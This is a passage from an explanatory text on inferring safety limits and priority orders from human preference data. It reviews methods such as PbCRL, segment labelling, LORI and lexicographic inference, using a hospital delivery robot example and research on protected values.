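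A model can fit these labels perfectly without detecting the problem. If it gives each safe run a learned cost of −1 and the bad run a learned cost of 3, every run is on the correct side of zero. The mean learned cost is −0.6, so training would accept the policy. But the true costs, measured from the limit, are −2 for each safe run and 48 for the bad one, so the policy exceeds the limit by 3 on average.

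In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that such lopsided costs are common in safety problems because one accident often leads to another. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is usually still close to it and may hit it again. They found that models based on Bradley-Terry tend to learn costs spread evenly around the middle, and so underestimate the mean cost when a few runs are very bad. Their method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), is meant to correct this.

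### How PbCRL learns a cost

For each pair of runs, the person says which is safer and labels each one safe or unsafe. PbCRL learns a cost for every step, and the discounted sum of these costs is the run's learned cost, Ĉ(τ). Training minimises the sum of three losses.

The pairwise loss makes the learned costs agree with the comparisons. If the person calls τ₁ safer than τ₂, the loss is

−log σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)),

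which is small when the model gives τ₂ a much higher cost.

The safety loss uses the labels and is −log σ(−Ĉ(τ)) for a safe run and −log σ(Ĉ(τ) − δ) for an unsafe one. With δ = 0, this is the imagined comparison with a run at the limit. A positive δ creates a dead zone between 0 and δ, and training pushes unsafe runs beyond it. With δ = 0, an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1 is already on the correct side, and the loss pushes its cost up with a strength of 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. With δ = 1, the strength is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5.

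Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone always gives unsafe runs higher learned costs than the ordinary loss does. The proof covers only the safety loss and treats each run's cost as a separate number, although in practice one neural network produces them all. It also doesn't show that the higher costs are correct.

The third term, the signal-to-noise loss, is

−ζ · Var(Ĉ)/H.

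Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the learned costs in a batch of runs, H is the entropy of the preference labels (a measure of how mixed they are), and ζ sets the strength of the term. Training can reduce this loss only by spreading the costs out, because H depends on the labels alone. The term is meant to help the agent learn, since it gets little guidance if all runs have nearly the same cost. In a navigation task with a limit of 20, the policy's cost halfway through training was 18.4 with the term and 24.8 without it. Both policies ended below the limit, but the one trained with the term earned more reward (23.4 against 20.7). With ζ ten times as large, the final reward was only 6.5.

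Training has two stages. In the first, the cost model learns from 18,000 stored queries with a fixed δ. In the second, the agent learns its policy while the cost model learns from 2,000 new queries about the agent's current behaviour. The program also adjusts δ so that the share of runs the model classifies as unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe. The second stage reduced the cost in the navigation task from 22.7 to 18.5.

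Meanwhile, the agent maximises reward minus a penalty on the learned cost. The penalty grows when the mean learned cost is above zero and shrinks when it is below.

### How close the policies came to the true limit

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six simulated robot tasks. In the first three, a robot must run fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the others it must complete a task without hitting obstacles. The table gives the average true cost of the final policies, with the reward in brackets.

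| Task and limit on the mean cost | Learner told the true costs | PbCRL | Ordinary Bradley-Terry model with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 4.8 (2,619) | 4.7 (2,367) | 5.6 (2,494) |
| Walker2d, 5 | 4.9 (3,057) | 4.6 (2,659) | 4.9 (2,807) |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5.0 (5,876) | 4.9 (5,247) | 5.9 (5,948) |
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) |
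| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) |

PbCRL's average cost was below the limit on all six tasks, while the ordinary model exceeded the limit on five. On the sixth, Walker2d, the ordinary model stayed within the limit and got a higher reward than PbCRL. PbCRL gave up reward for safety on Push, where its reward was a third lower than that of the learner given the true costs.

The Button results support the argument about means. The ordinary model predicted people's answers slightly more accurately than PbCRL, at 82% against 80%, yet its policy exceeded the limit by about a quarter. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a model's limit is in the right place.

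PbCRL also stayed within the limit in two simulated driving tasks. In a smaller test with language models, a separate model rated the PbCRL-trained model's answers as more harmless than the starting model's 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

### Can labels on single runs settle a limit on the mean?

Labels alone cannot show whether a policy's mean cost is within the limit. If the bad run in the ten-run example had a cost of 3 instead of 50, it would still be above 2, so a careful person would give exactly the same labels. But the mean would be 0.3, well within the limit. No loss function can separate the two policies using these labels. Adjusting δ doesn't help either, because one run in ten is unsafe in both cases.

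Comparisons add some information about the size of a cost gap, since people make fewer mistakes when the gap is large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers a run with a cost of 0 to one with a cost of 3 about 95% of the time. But with a gap of 10 the figure is 99.995%, so no realistic number of answers would distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 50.

PbCRL can infer more by assuming that a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. If it learns the cost of one contact from milder runs, it can estimate the cost of fifty by adding them up. This works only if the data include milder runs and the harm adds up in this way. The ordinary model in the table makes the same assumption and still underestimated the mean on most tasks.

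The size of the dead zone therefore has a large effect on the true cost. On Goal, with a limit of 20, the final policy's true cost was 28.1 with no dead zone, 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. A hospital that doesn't know the true costs could not tell from its labels that 1 is a better setting than 0.1. However, PbCRL did succeed with more than one set of limits. When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 on all six tasks, its costs were between 17.8 and 20.7.

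The experiments also assume that the same cost limit applies to single runs and to the mean. A script labelled a run unsafe when its cost exceeded the limit on the mean. A hospital may well tolerate 4 contacts in a single week and still want an average of 2. A limit on the mean inferred from labels on single weeks would then be too high.

It is safer to ask about whatever the limit applies to. If the hospital wants at most one week in twenty to have more than 5 contacts, labels on single weeks measure this directly. If it cares about the average, staff could label a policy's whole record over fifty weeks. The imagined comparison is then with a policy exactly at the limit. Even a fifty-week record may not include a rare disaster.

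### Labels for parts of a run

A label on a whole run also doesn't show which moment was unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show the evaluator the whole run and then ask about segments of it. A segment is unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point. The method learns from these labels which states are unsafe and gives each one a cost of 1. It does not learn how much cost is acceptable, so somebody has to set that limit.

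If p(s) is the probability that state s is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of p(s) over its states. This product becomes tiny in long segments. Even if every state is 99% likely to be safe, a segment of 1,000 states has a product of about 0.00004, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every state the label of its segment. The estimate for a state is then

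p(s) = g/(g + b),

where g and b are how often the state appears in safe and unsafe segments. The program treats a state as unsafe if p(s) is below one half.

This can mark a safe place as unsafe. Suppose the hospital robot passes the lifts once on every trip, and 60% of the labelled trips include a contact somewhere else. The estimate for the lifts is then 0.4, and the program treats them as unsafe even though no contact has ever happened there. The error is always towards caution. With enough data, a policy that keeps to the limit under the learned cost also keeps to it under the true cost, but it may give up deliveries unnecessarily. Only labels on single states are guaranteed to remove the error.

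One label per run was enough for several simpler tasks, such as running below a speed limit. For the Goal, Push and driving tasks, Chirra and colleagues used a label for every state, because the agent touched small obstacles only briefly in Goal and Push, and the first driving policies were so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. Segment length probably explains much of the method's poor result in the PbCRL experiments. With labels on whole runs, its reward on Goal was only 5.8, and its cost was 8.2 against a limit of 20. In Chirra and colleagues' own tests, with a label for each state and a limit of 40, its reward was 24.7, close to the 26.2 of a learner given the true costs.

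A cost learned with one robot can also be used to train a different one. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple simulated robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards, then used it to train a four-legged robot on Goal without any new labels. The second robot's average cost was 37.3, within the limit of 40, though it earned somewhat less reward than one trained with the true costs. A hospital that replaces its robot might therefore keep its old labels, provided they describe the corridors and people and not the old robot's movements.

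### Choosing which options to ask about

In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) reduce the number of questions by asking only about options that could still be the best acceptable choice. They assume the reward is known but the limit is not. In the hospital example, the reward might be the number of deliveries. Once the answers establish with enough confidence that P3 is acceptable, the program can ignore P1 and P2, which make fewer deliveries, and ask only about P4 and P5. If P4 is also acceptable, only P5 is left to ask about.

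The method assumes a linear limit, φ·x ≤ t, where x describes an option and both the weights φ and the threshold t are unknown. Because the limit is linear, an answer about P4 also gives information about P5. Options near the limit are the hardest to classify. In the worst case, the method needs four times as many answers if the closest option is half as far from the limit.

A linear limit can fit every answer and still be the wrong rule. Suppose the hospital accepts at most 3 contacts and at most 12 blocked minutes, so that only P2 and P3 are acceptable. The rule "3 × contacts + blocked minutes ≤ 21" classifies all five policies correctly. But a new policy with 5 contacts and 5 blocked minutes would also satisfy it, even though the hospital would reject that policy for having too many contacts. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only one limit and suggest extending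 it to several.

They tested the method in a driving simulation where each answer was only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". To fit these answers into the model, they treated an option's cost as the probability of a particular answer, so the limit applies to that probability and not to the size of the harm. The method needed about 100,000 answers to keep its guarantees. Narrower margins for error reduced this to about 1,000. With suitable settings, the method still always found the right option, but this was no longer guaranteed.

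The same simulation shows why learning a limit can be better than learning a penalty. A penalty that worked on one road had to change when the car's task or the traffic changed. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with the penalty tried to get through them to maintain its speed, while the car with the limit stopped.

### Corrections while the robot is moving

People can also show where the limit is by correcting the robot. In the method of Xie and colleagues, the person watches the robot and gives only a direction, such as "left". How hard they push doesn't matter, so they cannot mislead the robot by pushing too hard. The robot repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement, and the plan must satisfy

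g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0.

Here ξ is the plan, each φ is a chosen feature of it, such as its distance from a bed, and the program has to learn the numbers θ. Each correction rules out some values of θ, much as "P2 over P4" ruled out pairs of weights. The program infers that changing the plan in the direction of the correction should improve it, with safety counting for more as the robot gets closer to the limit. It also infers that the current plan is still safe, because people normally step in before an accident.

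The second conclusion is riskier because the program would discard the correct limit if a nurse reacted late, when the robot was already too close to the bed.

These assumptions let the method work with few answers. The program picks a value near the middle of those that remain, so each correction removes at least 1/r of them, where r is the number of unknown parameters. Suppose each parameter is between 0 and 1 and the person accepts any value within 0.05 of the ideal. The program then needs at most 7 corrections with two parameters and at most 276 with ten. If it reaches this bound without finding an acceptable value, it reports that no limit of the assumed form fits. Few of the other methods have such a test.

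### Preferences with reasons

A comparison alone doesn't show whether the person preferred a run because it was safer or only because it was faster. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also ask for the reason. The user first drives a car for a few minutes in a simulator learned from old recordings and deliberately makes mistakes, which produces unsafe examples without endangering anyone. The user then compares pairs of short clips.

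When there is one kind of hazard, the user says whether each of two clips is safe and states a preference only if both are. If only one is safe, the program records it as the preferred clip. When there are several hazards, the user picks a clip and names the most serious reason for the choice, such as a collision with another car, a pothole or driving on grass.

Each reason has a weight between 0.5 and 1, set in advance, which replaces the usual all-or-nothing preference in training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a weight of w sets a target of ln(w/(1 − w)) for the difference in reward between the two clips. A preference for the faster car might have a weight of 0.75, for a target of 1.1, while a collision might have a weight of 0.95, for a target of 2.9. Reasons therefore add information that comparisons lack about how much better one clip is, but much of that information comes from whoever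 chose the weights.

The result is a reward that contains no safety limit. Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that the reward model will prioritise safety because safety reasons have a stronger influence on training. But rewards add up over a run, so enough fast driving could still outweigh a hazard. For one kind of hazard, the program also records a tie whenever both clips are unsafe, so a light touch and a serious crash count as equally bad. In trials with real users, giving reasons could make the car significantly safer or help it avoid the hazards that users cared about most, though it sometimes made the car slower or less safe in other ways.

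### Who supplied the answers

| Method | What the person supplies | What the program recovers | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | A safety label for each answer, and separate rankings for helpfulness and harm | A reward, and a cost with its zero at the limit | Crowdworkers |
| Li and colleagues | The safer of two runs, and a safety label for each | A cost for each step and a limit on the mean total | A script, except for human labels in the language test |
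| Chirra and colleagues | A safety label for each segment | Which states are unsafe, with the limit given | A script |
| Lindner and colleagues | Whether an option is acceptable | A linear limit and the best option within it | A simulation |
| Xie and colleagues | The direction of a correction | A limit on each planned movement | People, in two simulated games and with a real robot arm |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Safety labels, a preference and a reason | A reward without a limit | People, in a driving game |

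The scripted tests don't show how much work some of these methods would require from people. PbCRL used 20,000 queries for each robot task. At the speed of the people who compared job offers, about 15 a minute, this would take about 22 hours, and watching two runs of a robot takes much longer than reading two job offers. Real users of the correction method needed only tens of corrections, but somebody first had to choose features that could express the right limit.

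Scripts also make no mistakes unless researchers add them. When 10% of the preference labels on Goal were wrong, the costs PbCRL learned were still much closer to the true ones than the ordinary model's were. At 30%, this advantage had disappeared. The crowdworkers in Safe RLHF disagreed about safety a third of the time. If two people make mistakes independently and disagree only when one of them is wrong, that rate means each is wrong about 21% of the time, which is between the two error rates tested.

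## Testing for and learning a priority order

Labels can show where each limit lies, but not which limit the robot should break when it cannot keep both. That requires a priority order, which is a strong assumption because no gain on a lower objective can then make up for a loss on a higher one beyond its threshold. Suppose contacts come first and saturate at 3. P4, with 4 contacts, then ranks below P3, and would still do so if it made 1,000 deliveries a day and never blocked a corridor. Researchers therefore call a priority order non-compensatory, and a weighted sum compensatory.

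A direct test is to ask the earlier question again: would any number of extra deliveries justify one more contact? A hospital that says no may have a priority order or a limit, but it may also have answered without considering the deliveries it would give up.

### How firmly people hold to a no

Psychologists call something a protected value if people refuse to trade it for anything else. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such values are absolute rules about actions and have little to do with consequences. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tried to talk people out of them. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals or building a water system with pipes that contain lead. Students called an action never acceptable, "no matter how great the benefits", in 57% of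 cases overall and 80% of cases for exposing the steelworkers.

The interviewer then asked the students to imagine a benefit that would make each refused action acceptable. They could do this for about half of their refusals, but withdrew only about 10% of them. The effect was larger in a later web experiment. Among people who had to think of exceptions for half of the items, refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those items and barely changed on the others (46% to 47%). People seem not to look for exceptions until asked, and even then they keep most of their refusals.

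Small risks weakened the refusals much more. In another experiment, 49 people judged a genetically engineered wheat that might cause allergies or extinctions. Some said the wheat was acceptable only if it had no chance of causing a particular harm, or not even then. Yet in those cases they approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and 7.5% of the time when the chance was 1 in 10.

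This applies to the robot because a contact rate is a probability. Suppose the hospital refuses one more contact per 1,000 trips but would accept one more per 10 million trips for one extra delivery a day. Ten thousand such trades add up to one more contact per 1,000 trips and 10,000 more deliveries a day. Baron and Leshner make the same argument about public policy, where a small risk taken often enough becomes a near-certain loss. The hospital could treat a difference of one in 10 million as too small to count, which would be a tolerance, but it would then have to say how many of these trades it would accept.

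Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that people with strong protected values made the same choices no matter how the researchers described the options, while the description swayed people with few such values. A refusal that someone has thought through may therefore be more stable than an ordinary preference.

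People also refuse trade-offs for reasons unrelated to a considered ranking. In three experiments in *Emotional Trade-Off Difficulty and Choice* (Luce, Payne and Bettman, 1999), people were more inclined to pick the best quality and ignore the price when that quality was emotionally charged or when they stood to lose some of it. Their ratings of the quality's importance did not explain the effect. *The price of not putting a price on love* (McGraw, Davis and colleagues, 2016) found something similar for weddings and funerals, where people searched less for cheaper options and were less willing to haggle. They avoided the trade-off only when it was between money and a loved one.

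A hospital may refuse to trade contacts for "deliveries" because the question sounds like one about trading patients for money. Some of those deliveries are urgent medicines, so the question can be asked twice, once about thirty deliveries and once about thirty patients who get their medicine on time. If the hospital refuses only the first version, it was avoiding an unpleasant comparison and has no firm priority for avoiding contacts. If it refuses both, the refusal may still depend on how the harm comes about. Baron and Leshner report that protected values apply more to harm that people cause than to harm they fail to prevent. The robot causes a contact but only fails to prevent a late medicine, so the hospital might protect patients from the contact even where the delay would hurt them more.

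### Steep exchange rates that look like priorities

A person can also behave as if one objective came first because no question offered enough of the others to change their choice. *Lexicographic answering in travel choice* (Killi, Nossum and Veisten, 2007) examined three Norwegian surveys in which people repeatedly chose between two trips. Depending on the survey and the set of questions, between 21% and 41% of people always picked the trip that was best on one attribute, such as price or travel time.

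Most attributes varied by only 25% either side of the person's usual trip, so a commuter with a 30-minute drive would never see two options that differed by more than 15 minutes or by more than half the usual cost. Someone who would give up 15 minutes only for a larger saving therefore looks the same as someone who would never give up 15 minutes to save money.

Killi and colleagues think this explains most of the one-attribute answers. In the survey of car commuters, 77% of these answers came from people who had already called the range on that attribute "very important", against 42% among everyone else. People with higher incomes were more likely to choose the faster trip every time, as one would expect if they valued time more. About a fifth of the commuters always chose the faster trip in any given set of questions, but only 8.3% did so in all three sets. Some people may still have used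 one attribute as a shortcut, although the surveys showed no rise in such answers as people tired.

The robot's table is also too narrow to distinguish a strict priority from a large weight. Suppose a hospital weighs deliveries and blocked minutes at 1 point each, as before, but deducts 40 points per contact. It prefers the policy with fewer contacts in all ten pairs, just as it would if contacts strictly came first. Yet it would give up P1 for a policy with 2 contacts, 12 blocked minutes and 85 deliveries, only five more deliveries than P2.

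Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, proved exactly when weights can imitate a priority order. Suppose each objective can take only a fixed set of levels. Weights then reproduce the order if and only if, for every objective k that has others below it,

wₖ × (smallest step on k) > the sum of wⱼ × (full range of j) over all lower objectives j.

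Weights can reproduce a strict priority order over the levels in the robot's table, with contacts first, blocked minutes second and deliveries last. If a delivery is worth 1 point, a blocked minute must be worth more than 110, because the smallest step in blocked minutes is 0.5 and deliveries range over 55. If a blocked minute is worth 111 points, a contact must be worth more than 26 × 111 + 55 = 2,941, because the smallest step in contacts is 1 and blocked minutes range over 26. Weights of 3,000, 111 and 1 therefore rank every combination of these levels in strict priority order. If two or more objectives can take any real value, no weights or other utility function can represent that order.

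So a finite list of answers can never prove that the hospital has a priority order, because each refusal only raises the lowest exchange rate the hospital could have. This may not matter for choosing a policy. If no attainable gain can meet the exchange rate, the hospital will choose the same robot as it would under a priority order. But to establish this, the engineers have to ask about gains at least as large as any the robot could achieve. Refusing 30 extra deliveries a day isn't enough, but refusing 1,000 is, because the engineers are unlikely to build a robot that could add more than that.

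### Only a conflict reveals the order

Even if we know that the hospital ranks its requirements, most of its choices will not reveal the order. Suppose contacts saturate at 4 and blocked minutes at 12, and deliveries rank last. P2, P3 and P4 meet both levels, so they tie on both requirements, and the hospital chooses P4 because it does best on deliveries. It would choose P4 whether contacts or blocked minutes came first, so the choice doesn't show which of the two it ranks higher.

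As Tercan and Prabhu observed, this happens whenever some policy meets every level. The table shows the result for nine pairs of levels. Where a cell has two entries, the hospital picks the left one if contacts come first and the right one if blocked minutes come first.

| | Minutes saturate at 12 | At 10 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts saturate at 2 | P2 | P2 / P4 | P2 / P5 |
| At 3 | P3 | P3 / P4 | P3 / P5 |
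| At 4 | P4 | P4 | P4 / P5 |

In four of the nine cases, the order makes no difference because the robot can do everything the hospital asks. A record of past decisions may consist mostly of such cases and so provide no evidence about the emergency in which the order matters.

A question about priority therefore has to describe a case where the levels conflict. With levels of 2 contacts and 10 blocked minutes, an interviewer could offer one robot with 2 contacts and 12 minutes and another with 4 contacts and 10 minutes. Both should make the same number of deliveries, so that deliveries don't affect the choice. If the hospital picks the robot with 2 contacts, the interviewer raises that robot's blocked minutes to 30, then 120, then 600. If the hospital switches to the other robot at some point, it does not put contacts strictly first. It has either an exchange rate between contacts and blocked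 minutes or a limit on blocked minutes that it had not mentioned.

Another useful option to include is a robot with 3 contacts and 11.5 blocked minutes, which narrowly misses both levels. Neither order selects this robot, so a hospital that chooses it does not strictly rank the two requirements. Such answers may be common. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being president and decide which of two government programmes to cut. When both programmes served protected values, people put one ahead of the other in 53% of cases and preferred to cut a little from both in 35%.

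In 23% of these conflicts, people also said that such choices could always be avoided, about twice the rate for ordinary values. A safety manager may well say the same and ask for a better robot. The interviewer can respond by showing the five policies, none of which achieves both 2 contacts and 10 minutes.

### Learning the order from comparisons

If the hospital has already compared many pairs of robots or recordings, a program can try to work out the priority order from those answers. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) introduced a method for this called lexicographically-ordered reward inference (LORI). LORI assumes the person judges each pair on the most important reward, and moves on to the next reward only if the difference is too small to matter.

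On each reward rᵢ, a comparison of x with y has three possible outcomes. With σ as the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model, their probabilities are:

- x is clearly better: σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))
- x is clearly worse: σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(x) − εᵢ))
- no clear difference: whatever probability is left

Here εᵢ is the tolerance. The person is more likely than not to call x clearly better once its lead exceeds εᵢ. The number αᵢ sets how consistent the answers are. The probability that the person prefers x overall is

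P(x ≻ y) = Σᵢ P(x clearly better on i) × Πⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ P(no clear difference on j).

The model prefers x if some reward favours it and the options were too close to separate on every more important reward. With a single reward and no tolerance, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With no noise, it is close to the lexicographic semiorder that Tversky proposed in 1969. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) describes this semiorder, which allows cyclic preferences.

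Suppose the hospital compares contacts first, with a tolerance of 1.5, and then deliveries, with a tolerance of 5 deliveries. Deliveries are counted in tens, and both α's are 4. P2 has one contact fewer than P3, which is within the tolerance, so there is an 88% chance that the hospital does not choose based on contacts. It then usually prefers P3 for its ten extra deliveries. Overall, the hospital prefers P3 with a probability of 78% and P2 with 12%, and in the remaining 10% of cases it sees no clear difference on either objective.

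P2 and P4 differ by two contacts, which is outside the tolerance, so the hospital prefers P4 only 12% of the time. That figure would stay at 12% even if P4 made 1,000 deliveries a day, because deliveries count only in the rare cases where the hospital overlooks the difference in contacts. Under the Bradley-Terry model with weights, enough deliveries would push the figure towards 100%.

To learn from data, the program counts how often the person preferred x to y, written n(x, y), and how often the reverse. It then looks for the rewards and tolerances that make all the answers together most likely, which means maximising

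L = Π P(x ≻ y)ⁿ⁽ˣ'ʸ⁾ × P(y ≻ x)ⁿ⁽ʸ'ˣ⁾

over all pairs. Contradictory answers are allowed, whether they come from one person who wavers or from several who disagree.

The program learns the order and the tolerances at the same time. In the experiments, both rewards start as the same mixture of the objectives, and the program adjusts the mixtures and the tolerances in small steps. If putting contacts first best explains the answers, the top reward moves towards contacts. In principle, the program can also discover an objective that nobody listed, provided the data describe it.

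Low priorities are hard to learn because they rarely determine a choice. Hüyük and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons by a person with ten rewards in order of priority. Letting the program use more rewards improved its predictions, but only up to seven, because the comparisons contained too little evidence about the last three.

### A simulated cancer treatment

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated chemotherapy, where each dose shrinks the tumour but also lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated experts wanted the average count to reach 5, and beyond that level cared only about tumour size. LORI had to learn both this priority order and the saturation level. The researchers trained it on 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment and repeated the experiment five times. They compared LORI with a method that learns one weighted reward from the same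 answers.

| | One weighted reward | LORI |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons predicted correctly | 89.1% ± 0.6 | 92.4% ± 2.7 |
| How often experts preferred its treatments to the clinicians' own | 65.7% ± 1.2 | 71.5% ± 3.8 |
| New comparisons predicted correctly when the experts really used weights | 97.0% ± 0.2 | 96.9% ± 0.3 |

LORI's lead in accuracy is 3.3 points, with an uncertainty of 2.7. When the researchers compared treatments from the two methods, the experts preferred LORI's 68.9% of the time, plus or minus 15 points. Such a wide spread over five runs suggests that LORI learned the rule well in some runs and poorly in others. The test also favoured LORI, because the researchers generated the answers from the same kind of model that LORI assumes.

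The last row of the table shows that when there is no priority order, a model that allows for one does almost as well as a single reward. A good fit is therefore no evidence of an order, since LORI returns two ranked rewards even for a hospital that trades its objectives off at an exchange rate. A better test is to compare LORI with a single reward on answers not used to fit either model, though in the simulation LORI's advantage was only a few points even when there was a real priority order.

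### Need and benefit in liver transplants

LORI's other test used real decisions about which patients on the United States waiting list received available livers. Hüyük and colleagues used data on 4,070 patients who were on the list in 2019 and 3,942 livers. They treated each transplant as a preference for the patient who received the liver over every other patient who could have had it, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons.

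They described each patient by two estimates. Need is higher when the patient would survive for fewer days without a transplant, and benefit is the number of days the transplant would add. With one weighted reward, a day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI learned two rewards instead:

- r₁ = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a tolerance of 0.8944
- r₂ = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a tolerance of 1.8830

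The top reward depends almost entirely on need, and the lower one almost entirely on benefit. Dividing the tolerance by the weight on need gives a threshold of 0.8944 / 0.0139 = 64.3 days, which Hüyük and colleagues report as 65. They conclude that when the gap in need is larger than this, the patient with the greater need is guaranteed the liver, regardless of benefit.

The learned numbers support a weaker claim. When two patients' need differs by 64.3 days, the model classes the needier one as clearly needier only half the time. At 100 days the figure is 62%, so a less needy patient who would gain far more from the liver still gets it in about 38% of cases. The needier patient's chance of getting the liver reaches 96% only at a gap of around 300 days.

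The top reward also keeps a small weight on benefit, so an exchange rate survives above the threshold, at about 139 days of benefit per day of need. If one patient leads by 75 days of need, another who would gain roughly four years more from the transplant brings the comparison back within the tolerance, and benefit can then decide it. (Because the published weight is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about three to eight years.)

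A steep but finite exchange rate might therefore fit just as well, though it could not be equally steep everywhere. The single weighted reward could have given need a huge weight but did not, presumably because small differences in need often failed to decide who got the liver. But a single curved reward, in which each further day of need counts for more as a patient gets sicker, might also let benefit decide between patients with similar need and let need decide when the difference is large. Hüyük and colleagues compare LORI only with a linear reward, and for the livers they compare the two learned rules without testing which better predicts new allocations.

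It is also unclear whose preference this is. The American system at the time offered livers to patients according to a score that measures only how sick they are. Clinicians could then turn down an offer and wait for a liver that suited their patient better. Hüyük and colleagues point out that one would expect this procedure to put need first and benefit second. Their result is good evidence that LORI can recover a rule from real records. We can infer little from it about whether anyone involved believes that a 65-day gap in need should settle the matter, since the people who wrote the rule, the clinicians who declined offers and the patients may all have wanted something different.

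The hospital would face the same problem if it fed LORI the robot's log. The log reflects how the last engineer configured the robot, so LORI would output the engineer's priorities as if they were the hospital's.

### Priority orders in consumer choices

Market researchers were inferring priority orders from people's choices well before LORI. *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019) defines the task as inferring such an order from choices between options whose attributes have a few fixed levels, such as brands or price bands. Unlike LORI, these methods require the relevant attributes to be known beforehand. That is a small drawback for the robot, because the hospital already measures contacts, minutes and deliveries, but someone would have to divide each measure into levels.

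In Kohli and Jedidi's study of preferences for notebook computers, only one person in five followed a plain priority order, but two-thirds followed some version of one. One version treats several levels of an attribute as equally good, much like a saturation level. Another ranks individual levels instead of whole attributes. One buyer put every Dell first, then compared prices, and only then preferred a Compaq to an unbranded machine. The hospital might similarly put keeping contacts to at most 4 first, then keeping blocked minutes to at most 12, and then keeping contacts to at most 2. An interviewer who asked only whether contacts or corridors matter more would miss this kind of order.

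*Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) describes earlier work by Kohli and Jedidi in which weights did not fit significantly better than a priority order for 67% of 69 people. Weights can imitate any priority order over fixed levels, so they always fit at least as well, and the researchers can only test whether they fit significantly better. With only a few answers per person, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that the person used a priority order.

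To deal with this, Yee and colleagues also fitted weights that could not imitate an order, because no feature could count more than four times as much as another. They asked 339 students about smartphones with 16 possible features. Sixteen features have about 21 trillion possible orders, too many to try one by one. But the feature in fifth place matters only for pairs of phones that tie on the four features above it, and those pairs are the same whatever order the four are in. Their program can therefore build the best order for a large set of features from the best orders for smaller sets. It examines only 65,536 sets, which took under two seconds per person.

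| Share of new pairs predicted correctly | Priority order | Free weights | Restricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, 339 people | 74.5% | 74.3% | About 5 points below the priority order |
| Computers, 201 people | 79.0% | 82.7% | 66.4% |

The priority order clearly outperformed the restricted weights in both studies. Free weights did about as well as the priority order for smartphones and better for computers. Many people therefore care far more about some features than others, but these data don't show whether they would refuse every trade-off. For smartphones, the priority order predicted new pairs better than restricted weights for 56% of people and worse for 43%, so it would not be safe to assume either rule for any one person.

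How the students were asked also affected the result. Some ranked all 32 phones, while others first picked the ones they would consider and ranked only those. The priority order was the better predictor for 62% of the students who ranked everything and for 50% of the others. Ranking a long list is hard work and may push people towards a simple rule. The full rankings also gave the program more pairs to learn from, which could explain part of the difference.

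One person's choices are often too few to identify a rule. *Inferring latent class lexicographic rules from choice data* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2008) sorts people into groups and learns one rule per group. That works for a television manufacturer with many customers, but a hospital has only its own answers to learn from. Ranking is an efficient way to collect them, since ranking 32 options gives 496 pairwise comparisons, about half as many as LORI used in the cancer simulation. The students took just under nine minutes to rank their phones when they could not sort the list beforehand. A safety manager could probably do the same with 32 invented robots, as long as many of the robots meet one requirement but break the other.

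## When a person cannot rank two options

A manager who ranks 32 invented robots will probably get stuck on some pairs. P2 and P4 could be one of them, if the manager cannot say whether P4's extra deliveries and fewer blocked minutes make up for its two extra contacts. There are three common reasons for this:

- **Indifference:** the two robots are equally good, and either will do.
- **Ignorance:** the manager lacks a fact that would settle the matter, such as whether a typical contact is a brushed sleeve or a fall.
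- **Incomparability:** the manager knows the facts and still finds that neither robot is better and that they are not equally good.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the engineers raise P4 from 110 to 111 deliveries a day and change nothing else. The manager prefers the new P4 to the old one. If P2 and the old P4 were equally good, the new P4 would have to be better than P2. A manager who still cannot choose between P2 and the new P4 therefore did not find P2 and the old P4 equally good.

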